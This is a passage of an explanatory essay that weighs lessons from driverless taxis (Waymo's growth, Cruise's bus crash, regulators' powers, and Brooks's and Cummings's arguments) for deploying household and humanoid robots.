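Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he said this prediction was safe, because Waymo was on course for ten cities by the end of the year and would then need five times as many by the end of 2027. Waymo had reached 15 markets by November, so it would now have to more than triple that number to reach 50.

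Brooks predicts that humanoid robots will remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036, and that walking models will stay too dangerous for people to be near unless somebody invents new mechanical systems. In mid-2026 he wrote that he had not seen a demonstration in which a robot could repeatedly help an elderly person physically with even one task, such as getting out of bed. He has sold robots for decades and has seen many promises about them fail, but his wrong prediction about Waymo is a reason not to treat his dates as firm.

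### Cummings's lessons

Missy Cummings, an engineer who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, drew five lessons for AI in general in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). She argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, and that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. She also argues that models need constant maintenance as the world changes, and that companies must plan for system-wide effects, such as streets blocked by stopped cars.

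One of her examples is the Cruise car that hit an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's software estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, and rejected lidar data that gave the correct position. An extra sensor doesn't help if the software rejects its data, and the same could happen in a robot with touch sensors in its fingers.

Waymo's school-bus fault and the San Francisco power cut have since borne out her points about maintenance and blocked streets. But she wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, and IIHS later found no such excess for Waymo. Data from early fleets can therefore make a technology look worse or better than it turns out to be.

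### Replies to the cautious argument

The most obvious reply is that driverless service has grown since 2024. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Karpathy's description of the deployments as "pretty minimal" was already becoming out of date when he gave it in October 2025. He also said they were uneconomical, and the growth doesn't settle whether he was right. Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

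Rapid growth after 2024 is compatible with what Karpathy said about the decade before it. Reliability improved slowly, and the service spread quickly once it was reliable enough. If other robots follow the same course, sceptics will be right about them for years, until deployment suddenly speeds up. The fleet would be small for most of that time, so many of its rare faults would surface only during the expansion.

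Patel raised a different objection with Karpathy, that much of the decade went on basic perception and on the common sense to interpret, say, a person waving cars down, and that today's general AI models already have some of this. Starting a robot on a new task might then be more like taking a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy partly agreed, but said the models still have many gaps. Wagner and colleagues' tests support him, because driving models often described a sensible response to a rare scene and then planned a path that didn't match it. This matters for other robots too, because identifying the right response helps only if the robot carries it out.

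Patel also pointed out that an extra copy of an AI model costs little, whereas every extra robotaxi requires a car. This is a good reason to expect office software to spread faster than driverless cars, but not to expect the same of other robots, since each of them also requires new hardware.

### Features of driving that may not carry over

Driving is a narrow task. Brooks counts three controls on a car (steering, engine and brakes) and around 80 joints on a humanoid robot. The car also does the same job on every trip, so a lesson from one street often applies to another. A household robot might fold laundry and help somebody out of a chair, and its record at one would be a poor guide to its performance at the other. A sorting machine has a narrower task than a car, so judging it by the driving record may be too pessimistic.

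Written rules make driving failures easy to define. A car that passes a stopped school bus has broken a law, and police can count the citations even if nobody gets hurt. No equivalent rule covers how firmly a robot should hold an elderly person's arm, so its maker would largely decide what counts as a failure.

Driving failures happen in public, where bus cameras, passers-by and local television have recorded Waymo's mistakes. A robot that nearly drops somebody in a bathroom may have no witness except that person. Its logs would matter even more than a car's, but they would also contain video of people's homes, which is a strong reason not to share them.

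Stopping is usually a safe default for a car, but not always. In the San Francisco power cut, stalled Waymos held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). For a robot that balances on two legs, stopping can itself be dangerous. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics solved a milder version of this problem for robot arms. Its circuit used the unpowered motors as brakes, so the arms didn't drop quickly onto anyone underneath. Brooks says nobody has yet invented an equivalent for robots that fall over.

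Some robots are easier than cars to move out of trouble. In November 2025 Brooks had to walk towards an empty Waymo three times to keep it from squeezing past a delivery lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. The warehouse robots from the company he runs have no remote operators, and anyone nearby can take hold of one and push it somewhere else, which nobody can do with a two-tonne car.

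Human drivers are an unusual benchmark because they injure people so often that a driverless fleet can have many faults and still prevent injuries overall. Folding laundry injures hardly anyone, so a robot that caused one serious injury per million hours of folding could easily be more dangerous than the person it replaced. Lifting patients is closer to driving, since carers hurt their backs and sometimes drop people, but a fair comparison would need figures for both.

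A regulator can order driverless cars off a road. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that California's DMV did so in November after finding that Waymo's freeway driving posed an immediate threat to public safety. The DMV could act because Waymo needs permits from it. Cummings wants regulators to set operating limits and issue permits for other uses of AI as well. That would be simplest for robots that a company owns and runs, as Waymo does with its cars. If households had bought the robots, the regulator would have to rely on the maker to disable them remotely or on thousands of owners to stop using them.
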